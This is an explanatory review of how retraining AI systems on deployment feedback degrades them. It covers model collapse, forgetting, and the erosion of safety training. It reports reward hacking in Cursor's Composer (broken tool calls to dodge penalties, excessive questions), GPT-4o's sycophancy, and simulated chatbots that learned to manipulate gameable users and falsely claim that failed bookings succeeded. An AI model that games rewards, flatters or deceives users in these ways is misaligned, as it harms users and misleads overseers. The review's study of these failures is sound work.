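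In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this with data from 130,000 patients in New York and Boston. They split the records into ten periods of equal length and trained a model to predict death on the first. They simulated its use in the next period by changing some correctly predicted deaths into survivals, retrained the model with those changes in place, and repeated the process period by period. The alarm threshold was low enough to catch 90% of deaths, so the main effect of a worse model was lower specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged.

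*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), the published version of the study, reports that the model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The 39% loss matches a case in the preprint in which doctors prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths and specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining. The average loss over all the retrainings was smaller, from 0.60 to 0.48. Some of the loss may come from a separate assumption that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe were neglected and died.

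A model that works well can also make the data worse for training another model. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a model that helped doctors prevent kidney injury, which also prevented some deaths. A model for predicting death, later trained on the same hospital's records, had 8% to 15% lower specificity. Recording which warnings doctors had acted on, or leaving out those patients, only partly corrected this. A company with several kinds of robot in one warehouse could face a similar problem, since each robot's actions affect the others' records.

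Evidence from a working system suggests a slower decline. CHARTwatch has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them and had already expected another 36, which limits how often an alert can change what happens. They used these findings to simulate retraining and estimated that each retraining would lower CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2%. The losses added up over time, but removing patients who had an alert and no bad outcome from the retraining data appeared to reduce the losses.

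### When repeated retraining settles, and where

In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, performance dropped over one or two retrainings and then roughly levelled off. The theory of performative prediction explains when a loop will level off like this. Let $G(\theta)$ be the weights that come from retraining on the data that weights $\theta$ produce. Perdomo and colleagues proved that for any two sets of weights,

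$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta') \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution of records can move for each unit of change in the weights. The constant $\gamma$ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Retraining moves the weights further when the data are more sensitive or the loss is less strongly curved.

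If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the factor in front is less than 1, so each retraining brings any two versions closer together. The sequence then converges to a single set of weights that retraining leaves unchanged, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable. With a factor of 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to that point to about a thousandth of its initial value.

When the condition fails, retraining may go back and forth forever. For example, a navigation app might predict a traffic jam on a certain road. Drivers avoid the road, so it stays clear, and the retrained app predicts no jam. The drivers then return and cause one. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 otherwise. Retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, although a constant prediction of ½ would have a smaller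 error.

This example fails because the data change abruptly at ½. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when the data don't respond smoothly to the model. Robots can easily create such jumps. Robin carries out the highest-ranked pick it can reach, so a tiny change in the weights can switch it to a completely different pick.

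A loop that settles may still settle in a bad place. There is a limit on how bad, at least by the loop's own measure. If $\theta_{PS}$ is a stable set of weights and $\theta_{PO}$ is the set with the lowest loss on the data it brings about, then

$$\lVert \theta_{PO} - \theta_{PS} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma},$$

where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a record. When a model has little influence on its data, $\varepsilon$ is small and the stable point is close to the best one. But a robot's actions determine most of what enters its log, so for robots the limit may be too loose to be useful. Finding the best point directly is harder because a developer would need to know how the data would respond to weights that nobody has tried. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, classify problems by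 how much of this information is available.

The inspection robot shows a more basic limitation of the mathematics, which covers only recorded outcomes and so doesn't protect against false records. Without an audit, each retraining multiplies the robot's detection rate by 0.9, so the rate converges to zero. At that point the robot passes every part, its log contains no defects, and its model fits the log perfectly. The model is useless for inspection, but it is stable, and no other model can have a lower loss on that log.

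The same thing can happen when the records are true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes models that remain accurate after deployment and still harm patients. If a model predicts that a treatable patient will die, and doctors withhold treatment because of it, the patient's death confirms the prediction. The paper also finds that when a model gets worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, this can be a sign that it is helping. A developer who judges models only by whether their accuracy holds steady may therefore keep a harmful model and replace a useful one.

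### Rare cases that disappear

A model can also lose knowledge even if every label is correct. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts how Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models on the output of earlier models and found that rare events vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed. Researchers call this model collapse.

An agent that learns from its own data can lose rare cases by chance alone. Suppose that one record in 1,000 shows an unusual kind of package, and that each generation of a model trains only on 1,000 records generated by the previous one. Even if each model learns the frequencies in its data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no such record, in which case later generations can't recover it. The chance that the case has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists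 two more sources of error that also build up. A network may be unable to represent the real data exactly, and training may fail to find the best fit that the network allows.

Starting each round of training from the previous round's weights can make the problem worse. *SIGMA* (2026) tested a language model that repeatedly trained on a mixture of real text and its own continuations of that text. Each generation either started again from the same base model or inherited the previous generation's weights. With inherited weights, the output became more and more predictable, and around the twentieth generation whole types of text began to disappear. This supports RECAP's practice of starting each round from the original pre-trained weights.

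The most important reply to these findings is that developers can keep their original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that collapse no longer occurred when generated data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. In the package example, the original record would stay in the training set, so the case could become a smaller share of the data but would never vanish. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reviews work that found that adding new real data in each round also prevents collapse.

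Later research has qualified this reply without overturning it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data, because generated records come to dominate the training set. *Context Collapse* describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Keeping the original data therefore prevents the worst outcome, but learning from its own output may still make the model somewhat worse.

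These results apply only partly to robots. A robot chooses its own movements, but the physical world determines whether a package falls, so its log always contains some fresh information. A language model that trains on its own text gets no such correction. The greater danger for a robot is that the range of movements it tries will narrow. A fleet that copies only its successes gradually stops using any grip that succeeds less often than the others. If that grip is the only one that can hold some rare package, the fleet loses the ability to handle that package. Copying only successes may also speed up this loss, since *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a finding by Qiao and colleagues (2026) that biased selection of samples can accelerate collapse.

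### New skills that overwrite old ones

An agent can lose common skills as well as rare ones if its new data don't cover them. A network's skills share the same weights, and training on a new task changes those weights to reduce the loss on that task alone, even if this makes the network worse at old tasks. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (May 2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues measured forgetting on real robots. They taught a model with 2.7 billion weights ten tasks, five for a single arm and five for two arms. The single-arm tasks were stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. The model learned the five tasks in each group one after another, with 4,000 training steps per task and no further training on earlier tasks. The team then scored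 it from 0 to 100 on each task, giving partial credit for intermediate steps.

After the fifth task, the average score was 31.4 for the single-arm group and 38.3 for the two-arm group, compared with 86.9 and 88.0 for separate models trained on one task each. In both groups, the newest skill was intact but the older ones were largely lost, and the score for hanging a cup, for example, fell to zero.

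The remedy was experience replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. One training batch in five came from a store of earlier demonstrations. By the time the model learned its fifth single-arm task, the store held only 25 of the 500 demonstrations for each earlier task. The average score rose to 97.2 in both groups. Training on all five tasks at once for the same number of steps scored only 82.6 and 83.2.

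How often the model trained on old examples mattered more than how many were stored. When 5% of batches came from the store, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 21.1 points from when the model first learned them. At 10% they fell by 8.75, and at 20% they rose by 1.5. At 50% they rose more, but the model learned new tasks less well. In a separate test, shrinking the store to a tenth of its usual size made little difference.

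The team then trained one model on all ten tasks, alternating between one arm and two. Replaying old examples in 20% of batches was no longer enough. During single-arm tasks, training suppressed the idle arm's movements and damaged the two-arm skills. The team raised the share to 30% and sampled two-arm examples twice as often as single-arm ones. Earlier skills then lost only 2.7 points on average. A replay setting that preserves skills in one sequence of tasks may therefore fail in another.

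Some earlier studies found that large pre-trained models resist forgetting, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the simulated tasks in those studies were too similar to one another and may have appeared in the models' original training data. Their own experiment is also limited, because it used one robot platform and trained on human demonstrations, not records of the robot's own work. It also presented tasks strictly one after another, which is a severe test. A warehouse robot usually sees a mixture of tasks, although the mixture changes with seasons and product lines, as it did in the Bosch factories.

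SOP and Learning While Deploying already use a form of replay by mixing older data with new episodes. The agent can still lose old skills that the stored data don't cover.

### Agents that change the data they meet

An agent can also raise its score by making its future data easier. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in the data that an algorithm itself causes. Suppose a news site scores its recommendation system on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score can rise because the predictions improve, or because readers with unpredictable tastes leave the site. The second case is related to reward hacking, but here the score rises because the agent's inputs have changed.

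Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision alarm that prevents crashes also changes its own data, as its designers intended. They are a problem when designers want a system to get better at predicting people, but it changes people so that they are easier to predict.

Whether this happens depends on the training method as well as the score. If training rewards only the immediate result of each action, an agent gains nothing from making later data easier. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent averages 0 points per move if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. Training that counts only the present reward should still favour defecting, and agents trained with a standard method almost always defected.

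The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards had not changed. The outer loop tended to keep agents that had cooperated earlier, because they were collecting the benefits when it compared scores. Cooperation was a failure in this test because it meant that the agents had learned to influence their future conditions, which the training method was supposed to prevent. Another standard method, Q-learning, produced the same failure in three of five runs without any outer loop.

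A simulated news site gave similar results. Adding the outer loop made the recommendation systems more accurate, but readers' interests also changed sooner and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The extra shift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that stronger learners are more likely to exploit chances to change their readers. Because the researchers designed the simulation to allow these shifts, it can't show how common the problem is on real sites.

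A company can run an outer loop without a special algorithm by releasing several versions of an agent, keeping the ones with the best live results and training their successors from them. For example, if warehouse robots can leave awkward packages for human workers, the version with the highest success rate may be the one that leaves the most packages for them.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit. Context swapping brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its original level in most settings, but it didn't work on the simulated news site.

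## What unintended behaviour has retraining on live feedback produced?

Krueger and colleagues had to simulate the readers of their news site, but companies with real products can collect reactions from millions of people, such as whether a programmer keeps or deletes a suggested edit, or whether a chatbot user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can turn these reactions into a reward signal and retrain a model on what customers seem to want, without paying anyone to label data. Retraining this way has also led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not want.

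### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Cursor, the company behind Cursor Tab, also makes Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrained Composer on its users' reactions in 2026, producing a new version as often as every five hours.

Coding agents usually train in simulated environments. A developer can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, but the programmer is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions avoids that problem. In each cycle, Cursor recorded how users responded to the current version, converted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from those sessions into rewards, and used the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. It then ran automated tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant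 regressions, and released the new version if the results were good. The published algorithms of SOP and Learning While Deploying have no such validation step.

The cycles were short so that nearly all the data came from the version being trained. Data from earlier versions would have made learning harder and increased the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helped.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results between groups of users given different versions. Agent edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much the agent improved.

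### Two ways to escape a penalty

Composer often calls tools, for example to open a file. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

This can happen even though training never rewards a broken call. Suppose a completed task earns $+1$, a failed one earns $-1$, and Composer completes 30% of the hardest tasks it attempts. A genuine attempt at one of those tasks earns $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. The probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so other responses become more likely, including broken calls, which training never penalizes. On tasks where more than half of attempts succeed, the average reward is positive and the effect disappears.

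Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would then earn $-1$, which is worse than any attempt with some chance of success. Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but their omission from the data is enough to explain the behaviour without any intention on the model's part.

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and a reply that only asked a question contained no edit to penalize. This was harder to correct because a good assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, so Cursor could not penalize every question. Because of a quirk in the reward function, asking too many questions never lowered the reward. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

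Cursor's engineers noticed the decline because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code. They changed the reward function to stabilize the rate, but Jackson and colleagues don't say exactly how.

A measure such as the share of edits users keep could easily have hidden this problem. Suppose an agent makes safe edits in response to 80 requests and risky edits in response to another 20. If users keep 95% of the safe edits and half of the risky ones, they keep 86% overall. If the agent asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the share rises to 95%, but users lose ten useful edits. The published results don't show whether anything like this contributed to Composer's gains, but the example shows why the engineers needed to track the number of edits as well as their quality.

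### Do real users make hacks harder to hide?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it "harder for the model to get away with". A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want to get their work done and react badly to a hack, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help when the reward fails to capture that, as it did in both of Composer's hacks.

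The argument works best for quick, obvious failures. If an agent keeps asking unnecessary questions or breaks a program so that it won't start, the programmer will notice almost immediately. Most Composer sessions were short, and feedback arrived within an hour of a suggested edit. But a complaint is useful only if it reaches people or software that can act on it. Users may well have been annoyed by tasks that ended in broken tool calls, but Cursor's filter removed those examples from training. Cursor says it discovered the drop in edits through monitoring, not complaints.

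Users are much less likely to notice code that works today and causes trouble later. An edit might leave a security hole, hide an error message or weaken a test until it passes. If nobody examines the edit closely, it can stay in the code for months, and a reward based on whether edits persist will count it as a success. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user checks the result, and argues that this will make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user will be judging finished work. That seems right for whether a program runs, but less convincing for hidden flaws, because someone reviewing several hours of work at once may read each file less carefully.

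Developers can also catch unintended shortcuts in simulated training, where there are no users to complain, so the contrast with live training is weaker than it sounds. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes one kind of simulated task in which the agent must restore a feature missing from a codebase and is rewarded when tests pass. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover Python cache, and in another case decompiled Java code to reconstruct an external API. Cursor found both shortcuts with monitoring tools.

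Some evidence suggests that training on users' real reactions works better than training on predictions of them. Many developers train a reward model, a network that predicts how people would judge an output, and then train the main model to score well with it. The main model can exploit the reward model's mistakes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a video recommendation system, argues that using people's actual behaviour reduces this risk. In live tests, watch time rose by 0.610% with real user signals and 0.537% with a reward model. But the system was trained to increase something close to watch time, so the comparison can't show whether viewers were happier with what they watched.

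### The GPT-4o update that people approved

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This happened even though OpenAI had people approving releases, a safeguard that Cursor's hacks might suggest. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. When one user jokingly proposed a cafe serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

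OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

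A modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal, but 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery changes the total by $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 2 = -0.4$, so training discourages it. At 40%, the change is $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 2 = +0.2$, so training encourages it. Training encourages flattery whenever user ratings make up more than a third of the reward, even though nobody has decided to reward it.

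Before the update's release, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy.

That last result was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the model had just been trained to earn better ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will earn more reward in training and score better on ratings in the test. Better ratings in the test can therefore confirm that the training raised ratings, but not that raising them was a good idea.

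According to OpenAI, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and give a somewhat different account. Three employees said that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the candidate's sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test had preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. In both accounts, the company had a warning from its testers but chose to rely on the positive results from users.

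The update was therefore a failure of an existing review process run by people. OpenAI had enough information to delay the release, but it gave measured approval more weight than expert testers' unease. That choice is easier to criticize in hindsight, because a company that blocked every version that felt slightly off might release very little. A test for sycophancy would have given the testers numbers to support their impression, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022.

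OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

The March version that OpenAI restored also had the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, which included the March version. OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases show why a chatbot's tone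 can be a safety matter, but they don't prove that sycophancy caused each crisis, and they can't be attributed to the April update alone, which was in full use for only a few days.

### What changed at OpenAI

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and poor reliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before its general release.

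Later models did better on the new tests. *GPT-5s Are Alive* reproduces figures from OpenAI's report on GPT-5, which scored 0.052 for sycophancy on prepared conversations, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

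The commercial pressure behind the April decision remained. In the same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that called for 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Companies can also have trouble finding sycophancy because it varies by subject. A 2026 Anthropic study, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found it in 9% of conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

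A less serious problem at OpenAI shows how a habit can spread after a reward creates it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The reward signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

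During training, mentions of the creatures also rose in answers without the Nerdy personality, at nearly the same relative rate as in answers with it. OpenAI reused the model's answers as examples for later training, so any that mentioned goblins could teach the next version to mention them more. The company found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5. It removed the faulty reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so engineers had to add an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

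The faulty reward came from OpenAI's training design, not from users, and mentions of goblins do little harm. But a faulty reward could spread a less noticeable habit in the same way. Users and employees noticed the strange word, and engineers could search for it. A slight tendency to agree with the user would be much harder to find in training data.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that user feedback could teach a model worse things than flattery. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training. It talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 on their behalf. In each round, the researchers retrained the chatbot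 on the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then used the new version to generate the next round.

The conversations covered four situations in which people might reward bad behaviour. Some users wanted approval for a harmful habit, some asked whether to try something risky, and some wanted agreement with their political views. Others asked the chatbot to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed, and these users couldn't see the error.

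Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining. The chatbot encouraged gambling and drug use, played down the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Tests on Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, produced similar results, so the effect was not specific to Llama.

In these first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for people seeking help with a harmful habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the harmful-habit experiment with a population in which only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning the chatbot could win good ratings from them by harmful means. The rest gave better ratings to sound advice. The chatbot could see a short description of each user, and it learned to encourage harmful habits in the gameable users while behaving properly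 with nearly everyone else.

A numerical example shows how such a small group can affect training. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 users are gameable, and some cue, such as a remark about trusting the chatbot completely, appears in the descriptions of 90% of them and 1% of the others. The cue appears for 180 gameable users and 98 others. If a harmful reply gains as much reward with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else, harmful replies increase the average reward when the cue is present. Only 2.8% of all users would then receive harmful replies, and a test without the cue in its questions would find none.

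The cue could be unrelated to gullibility. In one version, gameable users differed from the others only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to treat users who liked red differently from those who liked blue. In another, both groups began with identical descriptions and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half of the users in these tests were gameable, so the results don't show how well the chatbot would find a 2% minority without a description. But they suggest deleting personal profiles wouldn't be enough to prevent targeting.

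Standard tests often failed to detect the change. Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to each round of training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Retraining can also weaken safeguards when nobody rewards harmful replies, as the next section explains.

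Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but the booking chatbot unexpectedly switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to discouraging people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter recognized lies more easily than misleading suggestions, so the misleading suggestions stayed in the training data and kept earning good ratings.

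The study's main weakness is that language models played all the users. Real people might complain about a missing booking or recognise bad advice, and a real booking tool wouldn't fail every time. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of targeting can emerge, but not how often it would in a product. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real human evaluators on factual and coding questions. That finding supports the general concern but doesn't cover the more disturbing behaviour in the simulation.

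### Hearts and goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested a milder version of the same problem with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. People who used these reactions were more likely to keep using the chatbot, so hearts looked like a good measure of satisfaction.

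Only about one reply in 1,000 received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They compared three chatbots that differed only in how much weight the training gave to hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
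|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 0.72% | (baseline) |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye when the conversation wasn't over. In one case, it kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The two chatbots trained to earn hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

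The 28% increase in hearts is statistically solid, but it amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, compared with about 2,000 extra goodbyes. The goodbyes probably didn't produce all the extra hearts, since the chatbot also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts. The chatbot with the middle weight didn't repeat its goodbyes as obviously, but it already showed more than half of the total increase in goodbyes, so the habit had started at a weight too low to produce visible hacking. Lowering the weight reduced the problem without removing its cause. Han and colleagues suggest instead rewarding hearts only when the reply also scores well for helpfulness.

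They also found that the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They recommend using this score to screen new versions, but only together with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. OpenAI's experience supports including those checks, since a chatbot can earn more approval while giving worse answers. Meta's reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

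### Raising the score without the quality

Another possible remedy is to adjust the model's internal activity instead of changing the reward. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, identified patterns of activity associated with reward hacking and adjusted that activity while the model was running. This significantly reduced hacking with little loss of ability, and patterns found in coding tasks also helped in other domains. However, if a developer keeps retraining on the same faulty reward, the model will still be rewarded for finding another shortcut.

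*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes that incentive as a gap between $\hat{r}$, the reward the system predicts or measures, and $u$, the real value of the output to people. Training raises $\hat{r}$, but the developer cares about $u$. Reward hacking occurs when training produces outputs with a high $\hat{r}$ but not a correspondingly high $u$. The gap may be small in the developer's initial data and grow during training, because training steers the model towards whatever the reward overvalues.

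In all three cases, the feedback signal was easier to raise than the quality it was meant to measure. Composer could avoid a penalty more easily by making a broken tool call than by solving a hard programming task. GPT-4o could win approval by agreeing with people, even when they needed to be told they were wrong. In the simulated booking service, the tool always failed, so training could not make the chatbot better at booking, but lying still earned it a good rating.

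## Can harmless experience wear away an agent's safety training?

Retraining can weaken an agent's safeguards even when every task is harmless, every record is accurate and nobody rewards bad behaviour.

Before release, most developers train a language model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for malware, and to take care with risky actions, such as deleting files. This safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's skills, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that no barrier separates the two. Zhu and colleagues' robot lost the ability to hang a cup while learning other tasks, and an agent could stop refusing requests in the same way.

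### How task success crowds out caution

Suppose a coding agent asks for confirmation before half of its file deletions. Some users never reply, so the agent finishes 60% of tasks when it asks and 90% when it doesn't. If each new version is trained only on the tasks the previous version finished, the agent will ask 40% of the time after one retraining and 12% of the time after five. This happens even if none of the deletions did any harm, because tasks are selected only for being finished, and asking makes the agent less likely to finish.

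Refusals are vulnerable for a different reason: records of successful work rarely contain any. In the web test in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began every refusal of a harmful task with "I cannot". Records of completed web tasks begin with an action instead. Fine-tuning on these records (training a finished model further on a smaller set of data) made the model more likely to begin with an action on harmful tasks too.

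The fine-tuned model still had the ability to refuse. When the researchers forced every reply to start with "I can't", it refused all the harmful tasks in the web test. But its success rate on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%, so this method is too crude for a working product.

### Agents that trained on their own attempts

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured agents' safety before and after the agents improved themselves. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that turns a request into an answer).

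One experiment retrained the weights of four models using Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from whether the code runs correctly. The share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two coding models had refused almost a third of requests for malware, but after self-training they refused only 0.6% and 5.0%. In a separate run with a test every ten training steps, safety declined gradually. All four models had weak safeguards to begin with, giving unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests, so the experiment doesn't show how a carefully trained commercial model would change.

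The other main experiment used SEAgent, which learns to operate ordinary computer programs. A "tutor" component sets it practice tasks of increasing difficulty, and training concentrates on the steps where it failed. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. Unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after self-training. The retrained agent clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided and carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused.

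A more skilled agent will finish more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, so the team also had GPT-4o judge whether the agent had tried to do something unsafe. These attempts became more common in most categories, so skill alone doesn't explain the result. The figures for single categories are less reliable because each category had only about 14 cases. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block software.

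### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned five models on demonstrations of harmless web or coding tasks. Afterward, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 61.9% of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and its refusal rate fell from 32% to 8%. Qwen2.5-7B also carried out far more harmful web tasks (57.1%, up from 14.3%), but its refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. Before fine-tuning, it had rarely refused and had mostly failed at the tasks, so fine-tuning made it more dangerous by making it more capable rather than by eroding its safety training.

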